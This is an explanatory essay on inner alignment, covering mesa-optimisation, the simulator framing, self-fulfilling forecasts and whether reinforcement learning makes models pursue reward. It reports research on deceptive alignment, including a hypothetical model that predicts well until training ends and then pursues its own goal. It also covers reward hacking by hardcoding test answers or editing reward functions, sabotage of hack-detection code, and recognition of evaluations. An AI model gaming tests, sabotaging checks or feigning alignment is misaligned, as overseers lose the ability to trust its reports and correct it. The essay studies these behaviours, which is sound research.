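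The network might aim at accurate prediction. It would then represent accuracy in some way and choose its outputs to achieve it, which is what inner alignment in the strict sense requires. If it aims only at accuracy on the current token, it will give its best estimate. But if it aims at accuracy over the long run, it might predict badly now to make later text easier to predict. In the extreme case, it might try to turn the world into a supercomputer for making better predictions. Complete success at inner alignment could therefore be worse than having no inner objective, though whether real predictors act to lower their future loss is a separate question.

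A model might also predict well for the sake of an objective of its own. If it understands that it is in training, it can behave as if it shared the training objective so that training doesn't change its own. This is called deceptive alignment. An online essay, *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, illustrates it with a demon called Azazel, who wants ten trillion paperclips. Gradient descent happens to find a network that in effect runs Azazel, shows him the text and outputs whatever he chooses. Azazel predicts each token as accurately as he can until he is sure that training is over, and then starts working on paperclips. He can't be detected from the training loss, because he keeps it low on purpose.

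Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives about a 25% probability that AIs trained with baseline methods would perform well in training in order to gain power later. That estimate is for AIs that are already goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme, so it doesn't measure how likely a network trained only to predict text is to become one. One reader of the Azazel essay doubts that it would, arguing that a program that just predicts text must almost certainly be simpler than one that simulates a genius who wants something else and decides to predict text as a strategy.

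### Training stories

Of these possibilities, the one that counts as inner alignment in the strict sense is a model that aims at predictive accuracy. Most people instead hoped that GPT-3 would generalise in useful ways, such as translating and writing code. A model that is an optimiser may not end up aiming at predictive accuracy, but knowing this is not much use to people who never wanted that aim.

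Hubinger has since called this the "biggest mistake" in how the 2019 paper set up its terms. Those terms rest on the assumption that the right way to build an aligned model is to find a good loss function and then train a model that optimises it. Hubinger's replacement is the training story, which has two parts. The training goal describes, as mechanically as possible, what the finished model should be doing inside. The training rationale explains why this training should produce that model rather than another that does equally well on the data.

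The goal of the story in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is a pure predictor with a fixed representation of where its data comes from. Its rationale is that training on text is fairly unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and that tools for examining networks may be able to cover the remaining risk. We can then ask separately whether such a predictor would be safe to use and whether training would produce one. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues loosely call these questions outer and inner alignment, and both make sense for a model with no objective. But this approach requires developers to describe a mechanism, and for large language models, researchers can so far check only fragments of such a description, such as the circuit that predicts line breaks.

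### The predictor and the people it portrays

Text predictors complicate the subject further because they write in the voices of people who do have goals. In *Simulators*, janus calls the network the simulator and calls a character or process it portrays in a particular text a simulacrum. janus compares the simulator to a law of physics, which applies equally to people with opposite aims and to rocks. Two names are usually unnecessary for a game-playing agent trained by reinforcement learning, because the trained network is the agent.

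Janus concludes from this that a predictor can portray agents that pursue any goal, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the predictor's own ability, and calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. For example, a good predictor can write a villain's ingenious plan and then the careless oversight that ruins it, because stories often go that way. A network that shared the villain's goal would have corrected the oversight. The same network can also write both sides of an argument, or drop a character when the scene changes.

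The question "is it aligned?" can therefore be about the predictor or about a character. *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* combines this with the outer and inner problems, which gives four cases:

| | Outer failure | Inner failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Someone enters "How do we solve world hunger?" and the model accurately predicts a list of twenty more hard questions. | The network runs Azazel, who predicts accurately until training is over. |
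| Character | Developers reward answers that look truthful to a rater in a hurry, and they get a flatterer. | A prompt introduces Joe, a helpful expert, but the model infers that Joe is a schemer and writes what a schemer would write. |

In the story about Joe, a user wants the solution to a famous conjecture, so the prompt presents the document as the work of Joe, a friend who has always answered such questions correctly. The model assigns the highest probability to the explanation that Joe has been helping people so patiently to earn their trust for some purpose of his own. It then generates a document that looks like a proof but is actually a plan for a paperclip factory.

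Several readers objected that this is not a separate kind of failure. If the model is right about who would write such a document, it is predicting accurately, and the fault lies in asking a predictor for help in that way. The essay says that both character failures are also outer failures of the predictor. That description fits the flatterer less well, since the developers trained it with a reward, and the most rewarded answer need not be the most likely text. The table still helps in deciding what to fix. Fixing Joe requires a different prompt or different data, and fixing the flatterer requires a better reward, but neither would help with Azazel. The essay mainly objects to the simulator idea because people find it reassuring even though it doesn't address that problem.

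### Why prediction might be the easiest case

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think prediction presents the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because accurate prediction is a simple goal, at least for a network that has already learned a lot about the world.

The argument can be put in terms of description length. A deceptive network and an honest predictor must both encode a great deal about the world to reach low loss, so that part of their descriptions is the same length, but their goals differ. A deceptive network needs only a simple long-term goal of its own, since it can work out during training what it has to do to survive. An honest network has to contain the intended goal, or at least a pointer to it. Suppose learning favours simple networks, so that each additional bit of description halves a network's chance of being the result. If, to use invented numbers, the simplest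 long-term goal takes 20 bits and "satisfy human preferences" takes 50, the deceptive network is favoured by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. If the intended goal is instead "predict this text accurately" and takes 22 bits, the factor is only 4, and other considerations could easily reverse it.

Another version of the argument assumes that what a network becomes depends on the order in which it learns things, and doesn't rely on an overall preference for simplicity. The usual worry is that the network learns rough substitutes for the intended goal early on, and later understands training well enough to protect them. With a goal as simple as prediction, gradient descent has a better chance of correcting the substitutes before the network can protect them.

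Two features of prediction training also make deception less likely. First, the loss scores one token at a time and doesn't directly reward plans that bring benefits later, whereas a deceptive model needs goals about the future. Second, knowing that it is a model in training barely helps a network predict most text, so it may not learn this for a long time. It probably will eventually, because understanding what it is helps it predict papers about AI, the decisions of AI companies, and any text in the corpus that it wrote itself.

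The simplicity argument has a complication that its proposers take seriously. A predictor needs a rule for which text it is predicting, which they call its "camera". The rule might be "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", or it might be "whatever source best explains the data so far", which includes the possibility that somebody is simulating the data. A deceptive model doesn't have to store such a rule, because it can work out which answers serve its goal. It does need a way to recognise that goal, so the comparison depends on whether the camera or the goal is simpler to specify. They suggest collecting the data in as straightforward a way as possible to keep the predictor's camera simple.

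The bit-counting argument deserves only limited weight, because nobody can measure these lengths in a real network. Simplicity also doesn't always explain what gradient descent finds, as with the networks that arranged a graph's points in a map. The argument supports the claim that prediction is a less worrying target than "satisfy human preferences" better than it supports the claim that prediction is safe.

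It also leaves several dangers in place. Predicting people requires some machinery for long-term planning, because people make long-term plans, and later training could lead the model to use that machinery for its own plans. A predictor might also solve a problem by searching internally for an algorithm and running one that has harmful aims. Unlike an agent that shared our values, a predictor has no reason to avoid this. If we mostly ask about imaginary situations, such as what researchers would write if they had another ten years, we can't check the answers.

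Reinforcement learning raises the largest doubt. If developers reward a predictor for helpful answers, they might get a predictor that always portrays a helpful assistant. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) and finds it plausible but uncertain. Alternatively, training might discard everything except the part of the network that pursues the assistant's goals, and leave an agent. Even if the hypothesis is true, the predictor could earn the same rewards by portraying a very helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful. Developers can penalize the model more the further its probabilities diverge from the base model's, which should help keep it a predictor. But the more of a system's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the less we can learn about it from an argument about pure prediction, and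 a large share of the ability of the leading systems of 2026 comes from reinforcement learning.

### Optimisation inside trained transformers

Experiments on small networks provide some evidence about whether trained transformers contain optimisers. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers. In the simplest version, a hidden rule turns each item into the next one, and the rule differs from sequence to sequence. They proposed that the network learns each sequence's rule by running gradient descent in its activations while its parameters stay fixed.

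A small example shows what this means. The network sees 1, 2, 4 and assumes that each number is Φ times the one before. The squared error on the sequence so far is

L(Φ) = ½(2 − Φ · 1)² + ½(4 − Φ · 2)²

Starting from Φ = 0, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 gives

Φ = 0.1 · (2 · 1 + 4 · 2) = 1

so the prediction for the next number is 1 · 4 = 4. Two more steps give Φ = 1.5 and then 1.75, for predictions of 6 and 7, which approach the right answer of 8. The first prediction can also be written as

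0.1 · [2 · (1 · 4) + 4 · (2 · 4)] = 4

In this form, the calculation compares the current number, 4, with each earlier number, then adds up what came after each one, weighted by its comparison. Attention works similarly, and von Oswald and colleagues prove that a simplified attention layer can carry out exactly one such step.

For this to work, each position has to hold both the current item and the previous one, so that the layer can pair each item with the one that followed it. Their networks received only one item per position, but after training, a linear probe on the first layer's output at position 50 could read the item at position 49 almost perfectly. The networks had learned to assemble the pairs themselves, as the theory predicted. This held for both simplified transformers and ordinary ones with seven attention layers. An earlier paper, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient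 descent* (2022), had found similar learning algorithms in networks trained on regression problems. The 2023 result matters more for language models because its networks were trained only to predict the next item.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, worked out when training leads to such a method. They prove that a network with a single simplified attention layer and conveniently chosen initial parameters learns to take one step of gradient descent if the first item of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution. They also prove that one step often isn't enough to predict correctly, even when that first item follows an ordinary bell curve. This may be because the layer has one fixed step size, while different sequences need different ones. In the example, a step size of 0.2 would have reached Φ = 2 immediately for 1,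 2, 4, but the sequence 2, 4, 8 needs a step size of 0.05. Outside the conditions of the first proof, the trained network generally doesn't perform plain gradient descent.

Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimisers, and the networks do improve a temporary model according to a score. They also have a small gap between base objective and mesa-objective, because training rewards predicting the next number while the inner procedure fits the numbers so far. If a sequence doubles for a while and then starts to halve, fitting the past gives the wrong prediction. But the procedure adjusts only its estimate of a rule, and the estimate disappears when the sequence ends. It doesn't compare possible outputs by their effects, so it has nothing like Azazel's interest in paperclips. Saying that it learns a statistical model from its context is at least as accurate as saying that it pursues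 an objective.

Later work has mostly built optimisation in deliberately. *MesaNet* (2025) uses layers that solve this kind of fitting problem, and it models language about as well as an ordinary transformer. In one comparison, after 50 billion tokens of training, their perplexities were 10.83 and 11.00. This shows that in-context optimisation can work for predicting text, but not that ordinary language models do it. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) comes closer to the search for plans in the 2019 definition. It studies a task in which a model explores a branching set of options, and after each choice learns the value of that option and which others it leads to. The paper proves that transformers can implement search algorithms for this task, trains some on records of searches, and improves existing language models by fine-tuning. The search takes place over many turns of text, and the environment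 supplies the values, so the model doesn't need an objective of its own.

Readers of the Azazel essay disputed whether a transformer could run a general search within a single pass. One pointed out that a simple linear step can turn intermediate activations into a rough prediction of the next token, which looks more like gradually refining a guess than running a search and then translating the result into words. Another guessed that language models resemble a huge fuzzy lookup table of mostly shallow patterns. A third gave a chance of over 90% that some weak form of mesa-optimisation tends to arise, but a 75% chance that models trained only to predict don't develop mesa-optimisers with agent-like goals. These are guesses, though later research fits them fairly well. The objection about a single pass is weaker for models that reason in writing, because they can propose and reject options over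 thousands of tokens.

### One hard problem or two?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks that dividing alignment into outer and inner parts is a mistake. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) considers an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. To follow the two-part approach, its developers write an evaluator that scores plans by how many diamonds they are expected to produce, and then train the AI to care about high scores. If they succeed, the AI will want high scores rather than diamonds. It will look for plans that the evaluator overrates, so the evaluator has to be right about every plan that a very capable AI could think of. Researchers have tried for years to specify such an objective, and they haven't managed it even for making a single strawberry and then stopping.

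In Turner's view, neither outer nor inner alignment is necessary. A loss function is like a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, although nobody cares about lifted paws. Turner argues that human values came about in a similar way. The brain has circuits that reinforce behaviour, but a soldier who dives on a grenade to save friends isn't trying to activate them. By the standard terminology, such values are inner alignment failures, and they are the only human-compatible values we know of.

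The criticism applies particularly well to text predictors, because nobody tries to make predictive loss express what users want. In a footnote, Turner quotes researcher Quintin Pope's example of asking GPT-3 to choose hard examples for its own future training. GPT-3 can be led to choose texts it will predict badly, so it is not inner aligned by the strict definition. But it is doing what the user asked, and no sensible developer would want to train this behaviour away.

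A commenter who accepts the point about chisels thinks Turner draws the wrong conclusion. If the loss doesn't determine what a model ends up caring about, developers have even less control, and alignment is harder than it looked under the two-part plan. Turner admits to having no finished alternative and says the central unsolved problem is how to map training signals to the values they produce, which is a reason to study training more closely but not to be more optimistic. Turner also accepts that the two-part plan works for chess, where winning is exactly what we want and easy to check.

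Others defend the division as one possible way to break up the problem. In its broadest form, it covers every failure. If a model behaves badly, either the behaviour scores well on the training objective, or training has failed to make the model do what scores well. For a predictor, a harmful output is either an accurate prediction or an inaccurate one. The division works for text like the training data. But when a prompt is unlike anything in the corpus, as with GPT-3 and the latest iPhone, the training objective doesn't determine which continuation is accurate, so we can't use the division to classify the failure.

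The word "simulator" has critics too, some of whom doubt that it adds anything to "the model predicts which token would come next in its training data". They prefer to think about what exactly is in the data, because "simulating the world" suggests a fidelity that prediction may not require. Another objection is that the word describes only how a model behaves, not how it works inside. Defenders reply that it was meant to correct the mistake of treating GPT-3 as a single rational agent with one set of goals. The word is also a reminder that the training text came from a great many authors, so a base model's apparent goals should change with the prompt.

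That last prediction also follows from the plainer description, but it is easy to miss without distinguishing the network from its characters. The distinction is most useful for base models, whose characters are temporary. In an assistant trained with long reinforcement learning, one character appears in nearly every conversation, which makes it much harder to tell whether the goals belong to a character the network is playing or to the network itself.

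## Does a trained model pursue its loss or reward, and if not, what sets its aims?

A language model that pursued low predictive loss could predict the text better, or it could influence events so that the text became easier to predict. A model that merely predicts well has no reason to influence events, so checking for such influence is a good way to tell whether a model pursues low loss or only has it.

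### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose that people react to a published forecast. If a forecaster announces that an event is 90% likely, the announcement makes it 90% likely, and announcing 50% makes it 50% likely. Both forecasts are accurate. But the expected loss for the first is

−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and for the second it is 1 bit. A forecaster that cared only about its loss would announce 90%, whatever the event was.

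Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers are more likely to withdraw their money if a run looks likely. When the forecast is p, the actual probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all turn out to be accurate. The expected loss is about 0.97 bits at 60% and 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%. Pursuing low loss is therefore a reason to avoid 60%, but not to prefer a safe bank to a ruined one.

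Such a forecaster would often mislead people too. Suppose the probability of a different event becomes 0.3 + 0.5p when the forecaster announces p. The only accurate forecast is 60%, with an expected loss of 0.97 bits. Announcing 80% makes the event 70% likely and gives an expected loss of 0.92 bits. The inaccurate forecast has a lower loss because it makes the outcome more certain, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast between 0% and 100% that minimizes expected loss is almost never accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) also finds that standard scores can stop rewarding honesty once forecasts affect outcomes.

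Whether training produces a forecaster like this depends on which effects the training procedure counts. Write L(p, q) for the expected loss of forecast p when the event's true probability is q. If q = f(p), a small change in p changes the loss by

dL/dp = ∂L/∂p + ∂L/∂q · f′(p)

The term ∂L/∂p is the effect on the loss of changing the forecast while the event's probability stays fixed. The rest is the effect of the resulting change in the event's probability. At the accurate forecast of 60%, ∂L/∂p is zero, and the other part is about −0.58 × 0.5 = −0.29. A procedure that counted both parts would therefore raise the forecast and make it inaccurate, while one that counted only ∂L/∂p would leave it at 60%.

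### Why pretraining doesn't reward steering

A base model's predictions during training don't affect the text it is trained on, because that text already exists. If the network gives "chocolate" too little probability after "I really like", the next token is still "chocolate". *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, which janus posted in 2023, calls this kind of training "consequence-blind" because it rewards a prediction for matching the text and never for what the prediction causes.

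Steering towards easy text would raise a model's training loss. *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, a 2022 post, describes a hypothetical corpus in which "this" appears 10,000 times. In 9,999 cases, an ordinary English word comes next. In the other, a strange symbol comes next, followed by a long string of the letter "a", which is easy to predict. A model that steered towards the string would give the symbol a high probability. This would raise its loss in the 9,999 ordinary cases with almost no benefit, because the model's predictions don't affect when the string appears in the corpus. Even over a whole text, a network with enough capacity gets the lowest loss by giving the right probability at every step.

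Networks certainly think ahead, but this differs from steering because it improves predictions of text that the network can't change. On reading "The Eiffel Tower", a language model begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is". Later positions can use the results, so gradient descent strengthens early calculations that help later predictions. A network with limited capacity may even lose a little accuracy on the current token to prepare for a later one. janus describes an informal experiment, with no published figures, that compared four ordinary transformers with four that couldn't learn to prepare in this way. Being unable to prepare made little difference at 117 million parameters, but the disadvantage grew as the models got larger, up to 1.5 billion. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) likewise found little deliberate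 preparation in small models and signs of more in larger ones.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same fact. Interviewed by Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said next-token prediction isn't a goal because it "doesn't change the world." Predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. Sutton holds that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that without a goal nothing a model says is right or wrong. Patel replied that a model which wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but thought the physical world is different because a system there has to learn from the consequences of its actions.

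Sutton is right that pretraining gives a network no practice in causing outcomes, which is a good reason to doubt that base models pursue low loss. It is a weaker reason to doubt their abilities, because a network can learn from text how people pursue goals, and developers can then give it a goal. Sutton may not dismiss these models entirely, since he says they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

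### When a model's outputs come back as data

The assumption that the text already exists is becoming less accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a general cycle in which people act on a model's predictions and their actions produce the data for retraining it. Language models are part of a similar cycle. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that one model can pass its behaviour on to later ones through synthetic training data and model-written text on the web, without anyone choosing this.

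Retraining on such data doesn't by itself reward steering, because gradient descent treats each batch of data as given. In the bank example, if the forecast starts at 50%, runs happen 47.6% of the time, so training lowers the forecast, and after many rounds it settles at 10%. If it starts at 70%, runs happen 71.8% of the time and it settles at 90%, which would be terrible for the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated gradient descent reaches an accurate forecast under suitable conditions. The starting point determines which one, and nothing in the process aims for that outcome or searches for the forecast with the lowest loss.

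Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways a real incentive to steer events could arise. A network might run an internal search that compares predictions by their expected scores. It might train on historical data and then generalise badly when it detects that its forecasts now affect events. Or developers might select models by some process other than gradient descent, including market competition.

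Experimental evidence supports the danger of selection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which a small learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict on the next step. Doing this raises the squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it somewhat later. Learners trained only with gradient descent almost never did it. The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often accepted less accurate predictions now to make later ones easier, although the formula for the loss was the same.

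Their other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now, so a learner that counts only its present reward should defect. Over time, though, constant cooperation earns an average of 0, while constant defection earns −0.5. Population-based training again made cooperation common. A simple method called Q-learning also kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though there was no selection between learners and it gave no weight to future rewards. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each move. Since the learner usually repeats its last move, it mostly compares defecting after defecting (−0.5) with cooperating after cooperating (0), and so estimates a higher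 reward for cooperating. A learner can therefore act as if it values future rewards without representing the future.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Moving learners between copies of their environment, so that they couldn't benefit from changes they had made, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but didn't work well for the recommender.

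Hudson built the incentive in deliberately. The model predicted the results of eight possible actions, a simulated user chose between them using the predictions, and gradient descent took the user's choice into account. This setup can reward false predictions. For example, if one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, accurate predictions lead the user to choose the better action, and the model's loss is 1 bit. If the model instead predicts that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the user chooses the other one and the loss is 0.81 bits. In the experiment, the model's accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the user's results stopped improving. Hudson fixed this by scoring predictors against each other. An easily predictable action then helps every predictor equally, so none can improve its score by steering the user towards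 it.

Researchers have done much less testing for steering in language models. The 2022 post tried more than 1,000 prompts that told a model to choose at random between options A and B, where one option contained toxic or false statements. Base GPT-3 models stayed close to 50%. Three of four InstructGPT models, which had been post-trained, tended to avoid the offensive option. This looks like anticipation, but as the post acknowledges, a model could learn to avoid the letter "A" just because it appears next to toxic words in the prompt. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposes giving language models the prisoner's dilemma test, but reports no results. A model that cooperated with its future self might only be imitating people who do so, and the paper that introduced the test is probably in its training data. The case that base models don't steer therefore rests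 mostly on how pretraining works.

That reasoning stops applying once developers use reinforcement learning on long written solutions, because training then rewards early tokens for leading to a successful answer.

### Does reinforcement learning make a model want reward?

A simple form of reinforcement learning updates each parameter θ by

θ ← θ + ε · r · ∂ log π(a)/∂θ

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to its output a, r is the reward and ε the step size. A reward of 1 makes the output more probable, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. The reward only scales the size of the update. The network doesn't need to receive r as an input or represent it in any way.

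In 2022 Alex Turner argued from this that reward generally isn't what a trained agent aims at. Reward strengthens whatever calculations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those calculations were about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens them. The robot may later discover that the reward comes from a button, but training has never strengthened any interest in the button, and pressing it wouldn't get rid of any rubbish.

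Turner defines a "reward optimiser" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The usual argument for expecting such an agent is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward in training, such as putting rubbish in bins, and adds the familiar comparison with human evolution.

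Turner limited the argument to methods like the update above, which adjust outputs directly and don't build a model of the environment for planning. Gwern objects that this restriction doesn't help, because a simple method can produce a network that plans. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which tends to give a reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever, and if the experimenter swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly corrects it. A network with memory, which also receives its past rewards as input, switches to the right lever after about five failures, with no change to its parameters. Training has already taught it how many failures indicate a swap. If, to use invented numbers, the good lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 7/3. Five failures multiply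 them by about 69, enough to overcome initial odds of 50 to 1 against. Gwern adds that language models learn from text by people who plan, so they may have this kind of mechanism before reinforcement learning begins.

The lever example shows that a simple training method can produce more than simple habits. It is less clear evidence of pursuing reward for its own sake, because finding the lever that gives reward is the whole task. The network also receives its rewards as input, whereas a language model working on a proof usually doesn't. But a language model has a concept of reward and can often work out how a program will check its answer.

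Turner has since accepted that this matters. The original argument assumed that an agent forms its aims before it knows anything about reward, as children come to love their friends before they learn about the brain's reward system. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Their training text also includes claims that clever AIs seek reward, and they might act accordingly. Turner now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them unprompted.

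Both sides cite human behaviour as evidence. Gwern counts humans among the planners that optimise reward. One reply is that most people would refuse to leave their families for a machine that gave them perfect experiences. A defender of Gwern's view answered that people do optimise reward, but badly, because the thought of abandoning their families is so unpleasant that it outweighs everything the machine offers. But if refusing the machine counts as seeking reward, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

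Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 and 2026 that the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning matters more. Imitating people offers some protection, because a model trained to imitate them mostly does what a person might do, for the sorts of reasons people have. Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour gets rewarded, so the more of a model's behaviour comes from it, the less protection imitation provides.

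The penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its base model shows how quickly this protection could disappear. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives an output y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀ is the base model. Take a problem on which honest attempts fail and earn 0, while a cheat earns 1. Suppose the base model would cheat once in a million attempts. If β is 0.1, the trained model cheats about 2% of the time. If β is 0.05, the odds are nearly 500 to 1 that it cheats. Halving the penalty is enough to turn a rare act into the normal one.

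Perfect optimisation would produce those results, but real training may never find a cheat that the model tries so rarely. Experiments on smaller models also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly uses skills learned through prediction, so imitation may still shape how a model works even when reward determines what it does. Byrnes's argument is strongest for systems that discover their own methods over long training, because human examples then have less influence on both how they work and what they do.

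### Cheating on a test and wanting the score

Language models often earn reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked for a program may write the tests' expected answers into the code. Researchers call this "reward hacking", and many took it as proof that Turner was wrong. Turner answers that the term covers two different things. A model that writes in the expected answers has found an unintended way to pass the tests, and may aim only to pass them. A model that aimed for reward would also overwrite the program that calculates it, even when this didn't help with the task.

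The second kind of behaviour is much rarer. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit, ending with one in which it could modify its own reward function. The model modified the function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This supports Turner's distinction, although the experiment used a much weaker model than those of 2026. The models that reran nearly identical experiments for Epoch AI until one scored better by chance were also exploiting a test, and they could do this without any interest in reward itself.

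A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it pursues reward. A model that writes "To get a higher reward, I should do X" may actually want reward. It may also be using the phrase loosely to mean doing the task well, imitating how AIs talk in the training data, or seeking reward as a step towards some other aim, such as avoiding further training.

There is evidence that models think about how people will judge them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model wanted a high score. But a model that recognises tests can behave differently in them, whatever it wants, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about its aims.

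The model's motive helps predict what else it would do, though it makes no difference to someone who receives a program that fails outside its tests. A model that aims to pass tests has no further use for the grading program once the tests pass, while one that aims at reward would have a reason to take control of it.

### What decides between aims that fit

If training doesn't reliably make a model want reward, something else must determine which of the many reward-earning aims it acquires. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to reach a different object. An agent earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

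Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairs, including objects with colours and shapes that no agent had met in training. The training did not specify how an agent should choose, but a single score for each object, calculated separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90% of pairs left out of the calculation. The scores work like chess ratings. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time.

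The preferences followed a few patterns across 108 agents:

- Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest.
- Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal didn't share them.
- When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and the new feature less. An agent that learned to seek a red ring and then a red diamond would care more about red, and less about diamonds, than one whose first goal wasn't red.

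The last pattern makes sense because an agent that already heads for anything red will reach the red diamond, so it makes few errors that would teach it about diamonds. The order of training therefore matters. Brown and Young also built a simple model of how a few such values change during training, and it predicted the preferences well even for kinds of training sequence it hadn't been fitted to. These experiments used small image-processing networks and coloured shapes. But developers also train language models in stages, and the result suggests that the last stage doesn't simply replace what earlier stages taught.

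Language models differ from these agents because they have already learned a great deal about how different kinds of people behave. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the problem. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

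In a control experiment, the model trained on the same kind of insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour didn't appear. This suggests that training affected what sort of assistant the model portrayed, because secretly giving insecure code to a trusting user is evidence of bad character, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it is not.

However, narrow fine-tuning is an unusual kind of training and may exaggerate such effects. It leaves strong traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, apparently because the model overfits. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes these traces.

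*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, used more realistic training. It first taught a model about possible reward hacks, such as making a test program exit early and report success, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks that were vulnerable to them. According to a summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, models that discovered reward hacks during this training went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. When the model later worked on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

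One remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. It still hacked almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. The rewarded actions were much the same with and without this instruction, so reward alone can't explain the difference. What the model learned depended on what the action meant in its context, as with the insecure code.

If bad behaviour can spread this way, good behaviour might too. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores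 on that test, but not their results on separate audits.

However, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw narrow improvement when they trained on cases close to the test. Their broader gains came from material that gave reasons or described a character, which a model can apply to very different situations. We don't know how far those gains extend, or whether they survive long reinforcement learning that rewards something else.

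### Do aims generalise as capabilities do?

Aims can generalise at least as widely as capabilities, but training does less to keep them correct. A faulty method for addition will get some sums wrong, so further examples will correct it. But an unintended aim that fits every training task produces no wrong outputs, so more examples of the same tasks can't correct it. For example, Brown and Young's agents could still find their way through new mazes, but which object they went to depended on preferences that their training had never checked. In the studies of language models, bad behaviour spread far beyond the fine-tuning data, while good behaviour often didn't spread far enough.

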